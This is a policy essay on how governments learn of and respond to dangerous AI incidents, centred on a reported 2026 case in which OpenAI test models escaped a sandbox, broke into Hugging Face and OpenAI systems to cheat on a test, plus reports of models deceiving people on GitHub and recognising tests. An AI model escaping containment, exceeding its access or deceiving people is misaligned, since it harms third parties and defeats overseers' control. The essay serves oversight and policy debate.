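In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally prevent such attacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software around the sandbox. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems to find them.

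The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype carried out most of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Many copies were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and about 700 joined in. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, but nobody was hurt.

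| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in testing reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| About 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the attack and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing who was responsible |
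| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that describes the earlier warning signs |

It is less clear when OpenAI connected those signs with the attack. The company said its own security team discovered the activity. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI (Paganini, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites the Wall Street Journal for the ten-day delay. On any of these accounts, Hugging Face learned of the attack from its own defences.

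California did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that nobody had died or been injured and that the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the definition's clause on deception could have applied.

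They think that clause could be read either way, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to meet is that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk, since a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. One could answer that an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control combines two of the three kinds of conduct that worried the legislature, but the state evidently did not accept that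 reading.

New York's law was not yet in force, and it uses the same definition, so it would have raised the same doubts. The EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's role would be enough to trigger a report.

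If the incident had qualified everywhere, OpenAI's report would have been due on 24 July in New York and 5 August in California, counting from the company's announcement on 21 July. Neither report would have told officials much that they could not read in the news. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the deadlines would have been 30 June in New York, about eleven days before the break-in, and 12 July in California, a day after it began. The EU's Act itself sets no fixed number of days for reporting.

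Even an early report might not have reached Hugging Face. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it has no provision for warning companies that might be the next victims. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to describe their failures, but it makes the reports less useful as warnings.

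The break-in was one of several such incidents. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, none of these incidents triggered SB 53 either. The Decoder reported that the research group METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. For now, the public count of escapes depends largely on which companies choose to announce them.

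### Whether the EU's research exemption covers testing

The European Commission is trying to determine how far its law applies inside a company's laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The AI Office has asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the inquiry in October.

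Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, although OpenAI had not planned to test anything there, and the clause seems to have been written for deliberate trials.

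The Commission may have another route. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The offence would then be the developer's poor preparation rather than the experiment itself. This argument would still have to overcome the exemption if the duty to assess risk begins only when a model goes on sale. The timing is also a problem, because the Hugging Face attack took place about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

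Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to the same report. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The outcome matters because companies usually have their most capable models in-house before anyone else can use them, and sometimes run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the EU's incident rules do not apply during the period when outsiders know least about a model.

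### What a year of SB 53 has shown

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence so far of how California's law works, and it mostly shows what the law missed. There are no official incident figures. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymous, aggregated annual summaries from 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

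*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives a more sympathetic assessment. It describes SB 53 as a way to ease the choice between legislating too early and waiting too long. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, they design their own safeguards and publish the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law's design.

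The means of checking safety plans and incident reports are less developed than the requirements to produce them. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also treat some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The study's contributors are well informed, but not all are disinterested. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

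After nearly a year, there is evidence that other states will adopt laws like SB 53 and that outsiders will use published plans to challenge companies, but none yet that SB 53 has made a model safer.

### Whether a weak plan is better than none

Critics mainly object that a company can comply by publishing a weak plan. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could define a dangerous capability so narrowly that none of its models would ever have one. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because that leaves them fewer commitments to violate. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds.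 SB 53 would not prevent such changes, but it would require a large developer to publish and justify them.

Defenders reply that nobody knows enough to write good detailed standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A rule written in 2023, for example, might well have focused on what chatbots tell their users and overlooked what agents do inside a company's own network. If every company has to publish its plan, legislators can compare the plans and turn the best practices into requirements, and incident reports would show which safeguards fail.

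This is a good argument for disclosure, but it works only if the facts become known. In the Hugging Face case, most of them came from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups to which the company gave access on its own terms. Mission Local reported that the groups' inquiry covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. It also reported that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked, which were some of the questions a legislator would most want answered.

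Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events based on what they reveal rather than the harm they have already done. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, including those involving unreleased models. To limit the burden, they could put less urgent incidents in periodic reports and, during an emergency, send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have investigative powers, since no form can anticipate every question. New York's new office can write rules, which may help clarify the existing definition, but it presumably cannot replace a definition set by statute.

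In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover incidents in which a model could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, but a trigger this specific could easily miss other kinds of incident. It would not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or their first access to the internet in May, unless someone already saw a threat to an outside company.

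Even a much better report would leave officials with two problems. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law grants no emergency powers, so an agency that learned of an imminent catastrophe could not use SB 53 to stop it. The agency would also be relying on the company's own account, because SB 53 does not require an independent check.

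## Independent testing and audits of AI models

Instead of relying on a developer's own account, a government can have someone else evaluate the developer's models or audit the company. An evaluation tests the model, for example to see whether it can break into a well-defended network. An audit checks whether the company's staff ran the tests promised in its safety framework and fixed the problems they found. Neither determines whether a model may be released. A model found to be very good at hacking can still go on sale if nobody has the power to stop it, and a company can pass an audit by fully following a weak plan.

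Testing a model takes engineers who can push it to its limits, while auditing a company mostly takes people who can read its records and question its staff, so one firm may not be good at both. Official language often blurs this difference. In December 2026, for example, the companies behind the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

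### How a pre-release test works

To find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a developer can give testers a version close to the one it plans to sell, since further training could change what the model can do. The testers may be its own staff, a contractor or a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. Ideally, they also get a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, because a determined user may get around the filters and someone who steals the model could remove them.

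The testers then set the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and using it to enter a practice network. They give the model the tools a real attacker would have and let it try many times, because testing with fewer tools or attempts can make a model look safer than it is. They measure how often it succeeds, how much of the task it completes and how much human help it needs. Testers can't let volunteers build a pathogen, so for biological risks they may compare how well novices plan the laboratory steps with and without the model's help.

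The scores mean little without a threshold fixed in advance. California's law lets the developer choose both the threshold and the response. The developer might add filters, guard the model more closely against theft, sell it only to vetted customers or not sell it at all. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in the world's software. No law required the company to restrict access, but it chose to offer the model only to vetted customers. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that these were at first a small group of partners, such as technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations by June.

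### Who pays and who sees the results

American officials and legislators have put forward four main designs for outside checks.

| Design | Who pays | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government access (order of 2 June 2026) | The government pays for its tests; the developer bears any delay | Officials, who may share them with developers and researchers | No set consequence |
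| Company-hired auditors (accord of 29 September 2026) | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The developer has promised to fix the problem |
| Annual audits (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | The auditor recommends improvements; the state can seek fines for violations |
| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act draft) | Presumably the government | The government | A regulator could block the model |

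**Voluntary government access.** The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

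The test covers only hacking, so the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological virus would not qualify a model. This is a serious gap for a policy meant to prevent mass death. In August the administration briefed leading companies on a more detailed framework, which it does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either term. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Officials want models to be as close to launch-ready as possible, so they will test something very like the final product, but the developer will have little time to fix any problems they find.

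Officials have a reason to keep tests secret, because developers would learn from a published test what to train for, and attackers might learn what works. But outsiders then cannot check whether the tests are good or whether officials treat companies alike. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead role a significant choice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. Representative Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work.

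It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order has no penalty for staying out, but companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts. The Center for American Progress goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, pointing out that OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, two weeks after the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. At the officials' request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. Government concern can therefore delay a release, but there is no public rule for when it will.

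**Company-hired auditors.** The accord of 29 September asks companies to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that enter outside systems.
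- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

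A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The name reflects Trump's order that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", not a focus on more advanced systems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and plans a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. It did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting.

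In December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The boards will probably hold their first reviews before an auditor hired in late December has found much. The auditors may also have to judge each company by standards it wrote itself, and none of the four layers requires the auditors' findings to be published.

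**Audits required by law.** Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to the same large developers as California's law, and from 1 January 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year. The law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result.

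The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make it work on site and forbid it to take notes or copies. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's sales for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

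Illinois requires an outside check that California's law lacks, but the auditor only has to establish whether the company assessed its models as its framework promised, and does not have to test any model. The audit also does not cover the Act's separate rules on reporting incidents to the state. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised biological test, the state could seek a fine, but the Act would not take the model off the market.

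**Government evaluators inside companies.** The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would resemble the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear power plants. They could examine a model months before release and ask for another test as soon as something looked odd. The developer would not choose or pay the evaluators, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers may gradually adopt the engineers' views, so a government would probably have to rotate its staff. It would also have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more, and trust them with some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

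### What testing has found

In July 2026, the UK institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. According to Nolan, the institute discovered, partly by accident, that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), manipulated people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails.

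The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Ordinary customers would also have used the models with the filters on. But the institute's researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned from the practice targets to real ones. Both developers had already released versions of these models to at least some customers, so earlier tests had either missed the behaviour or not looked for it.

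Developers' own tests have had similar results. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the contractor that ran the test, had mistakenly left the model with internet access. Anthropic has reported four such cases, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. These incidents are useful evidence about loss of control, but they also show that a badly contained test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. The UK institute is building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

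In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Engineers can easily fix flaws like these because they can locate them in the software, but they have no comparable way to find and remove a model's tendency to deceive strangers.

### Why a good result proves little

One test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no number of tests can prove that it is unable to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or a user may later combine the model with better tools. Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 tasks without a disastrous result (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would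 do the disastrous thing about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need roughly 30,000 tasks without a disastrous result, and the tasks would have to resemble real use.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. This is a problem for tests of whether a model will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching. It matters less for tests of ability, unless a model deliberately does badly on them.

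A test tied to release can also miss a model that the developer never releases. The research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never released, so the June order's 30-day period would never have begun. The August framework would reportedly limit employees' use of a model while the government reviews it, but only after the company submits it. Illinois, like California, requires summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, and the accord's controls are supposed to apply during training. Under both the state laws and the accord, officials would still depend on what the company looked for. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to see an unreleased model if the law gave them access to everything, not only to products nearing launch.

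### Lessons from financial auditing

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to avoid criticizing that client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Enron went bankrupt the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Illinois bans tying an AI auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it has no such board and does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling other services to the same developer. A developer can also replace an auditor after a critical report.

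The telephone company WorldCom offers a more encouraging precedent for the accord's internal teams. In 2002 its internal audit team, led by Cynthia Cooper, discovered that managers had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor there too and had missed it. Cooper took the evidence to the audit committee of the board, and WorldCom admitted a misstatement of $3.8 billion. Her team succeeded because it had access to the accounts and could go to the board without going through the executives responsible. An AI company's internal team would need the same. It would also need to find problems sooner, because the fraud had gone on for more than a year before Cooper uncovered it, and a pathogen can't be recalled after its release in the way that accounts can be corrected.

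Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may help more than telling auditors to be independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. At some factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and they knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. A state could try the same with AI developers, charging them a fee to pay for auditors that the state selects. Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of running its law. But rechecking works only if there is a right answer to compare with, and the risk from a model is much harder to measure than pollution.

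Another option for Congress is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have CAISI run a system of private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether it is worth building a private industry of assessors from scratch for only about five frontier developers. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent.

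One proposal would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test AI models before release, but would let developers go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The policy's success would depend heavily on CAISI's capacity, because an understaffed agency would delay companies without revealing much about their models. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI.

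## Government approval before release and emergency power to stop a model

When government testing has a deadline, the developer still makes the final decision. Licensing gives that decision to the government, so a company may not train, use or release a model without permission. An emergency power requires no permission in advance but lets an official or a court stop a particular model once there is evidence of danger.

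The United States uses both prior approval and emergency powers to regulate aircraft. An airliner design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it may carry passengers, and the FAA can ground it later. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified, but two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Approval did not prevent the deaths because the safety assessment, much of which the FAA had left to Boeing, was poor. The FAA did not ground the plane until three days after the second crash.

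### The burden of proof

Licensing requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. Who has the burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is in most cases with AI models, because a good test result proves little. For example, if testers could not tell whether a model would help an amateur make a virus, a licensing rule would prevent its release, but a government with only an emergency power could not take it off the market.

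Drug regulation shows how much it can matter whether a company must show that its product is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law then, the application would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, could not prove that the drug was harmful, but she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. If she had needed proof of danger, she could not have stopped the drug. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Congress ended automatic approval the following year. A proposal to let AI developers go ahead when the regulator misses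 a deadline would bring back roughly the same rule.

Licensing also holds back safe and useful products. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits but would prevent any catastrophe the model would otherwise cause. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million per life, the delay is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If it would kill a million people, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A court that blocked releases only when catastrophe was more likely than not would therefore allow far too many releases that risk deaths on this scale, while a licensing office that required near-certainty of safety would hold back too many models that could do only modest harm. The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer gets stronger as the possible death toll rises.

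### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2023 the office of Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a bipartisan licensing framework that would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programmes for testing, risk management and incident reporting. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a similar aim, in 2024. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

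The Trump administration ruled out compulsory licensing in its order of 2 June 2026 but then adopted something close to it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which removed both from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let companies and government agencies use Mythos again. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

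The government can evidently stop a model within days under existing law. But the August framework remains secret, so companies cannot prepare to meet its standard. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The bills in Congress

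In June 2026, the most prominent House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would not have let any agency block a model. It relied on private audits after training, so IAPP's *A view from DC* distinguished it from licensing. By early December, there were three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a stricter design.

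| Proposal | What a developer needs | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December) | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Compliance with binding federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
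| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, but no compliance with binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| ControlAI's proposal | A licence before training and another for each application | A new regulator would oversee development through the licences | A board of experts within the regulator |

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. They think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The developer would carry the burden of proof, but private organisations would supply the evidence, so the regulator would need enough staff of its own to recognise a poor test. Approval before release would also not cover models kept inside the company, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face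 attack.

The draft SAFE AI Act would cover such a prototype, since the government would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. A model would have to meet federal standards, and even if it did, the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also has clauses on liability and on the growth of capabilities. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

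The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If government evaluators arrive only with those measures, the Secretary would have to prove until then that a model is dangerous without the people best placed to find the danger. The alternative is to rush the standards, but a bad standard could be worse than a late one if companies treat it as proof of safety. Congress could reduce the problem by sending in evaluators early and letting them work before the standards are finished.

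The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have licensed auditors instead of models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would have had 180 days to write rules on licensing the auditors and on the minimum contents of safety frameworks. The July version would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, which the revised version does not do. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Without binding safety standards, a regulator who wanted to block a model would presumably have to argue that it was dangerous, because it would not have broken any federal limit.

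ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval for products very similar to existing ones.

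The limit for data centres, 10¹⁷ operations per second, is very low. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which companies used to train models in 2023, could reach it. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take just over three years. The compute licence would therefore cover thousands of sites that could not train a frontier model alone in any reasonable time. This would make it harder to split a secret training run between small data centres, but would also bring universities and ordinary businesses under the regulator.

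ControlAI would also prohibit some systems regardless of size, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Leading developers already use their models to improve other AI, so the rule would change how they work immediately. The proposed regulator would be an independent commission whose members are confirmed by the Senate. It would collect fees from the industry, like those that help fund the FDA. The commission would probably take more than two years to set up, although ControlAI accepts that Congress could keep the work in the Commerce Department.

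### How dangerous a model must be

A law granting an emergency power must say when the government can use it, and Anthropic's attempt to define those conditions drew strong criticism in October 2026. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a model escaping its developer's control, or someone making or releasing a biological weapon.

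The trigger, as Politico described it, would probably work as follows:

| Case | Is the cause on the list? | Could the government block the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group is using a model to make a virus | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents are about to shut down a region's power grid | Yes | Yes |
| A model could guide an amateur through making a virus, but nobody knows of a plot | Yes | Doubtful, because the danger may not be imminent |
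| Agents break into a company such as Hugging Face, hurt nobody and do limited damage | Yes | Probably not |
| A model secretly gives its successor harmful goals | Perhaps, as evasion of controls | Doubtful, because the harm may be years away |
| A model helps someone make a nerve agent | No | No, unless another listed cause applies |
| A chatbot contributes to hundreds of separate suicides | No | No |

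The word "imminent" narrows the power more than the death threshold does. Removing it would let officials act when they found a dangerous ability, before anyone had used it. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to ten would add few biological cases, because almost any pathogen that spreads between people could kill more than 50. It would help mainly with incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody but showed that a developer had lost control.

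To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). He thought the bill might make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against a frontier model.

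Officials would also have trouble getting evidence. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But they could certify themselves, the developer could choose and pay them, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Hashim still considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act.

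*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. The company wanted courts to act as quickly as they do on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. The draft's numbers came from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

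California, however, uses those numbers to define the risks a developer must plan for, and a developer can plan for a danger years before it is imminent. The same numbers are much stricter as a condition for stopping a model. The comparison with workplace safety is also awkward for Anthropic because, as Mowshowitz points out, the law on imminent dangers at work lets a court issue a temporary order before it has heard the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks a formal power to do this would be better than the improvised action against Fable 5, which he believes damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

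Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were considering a draft in September that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The model would be unavailable during the challenge, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could stay in use while the department prepared its case and the court considered it. If a model is helping someone make a weapon, a few more weeks of access could determine whether anyone dies.

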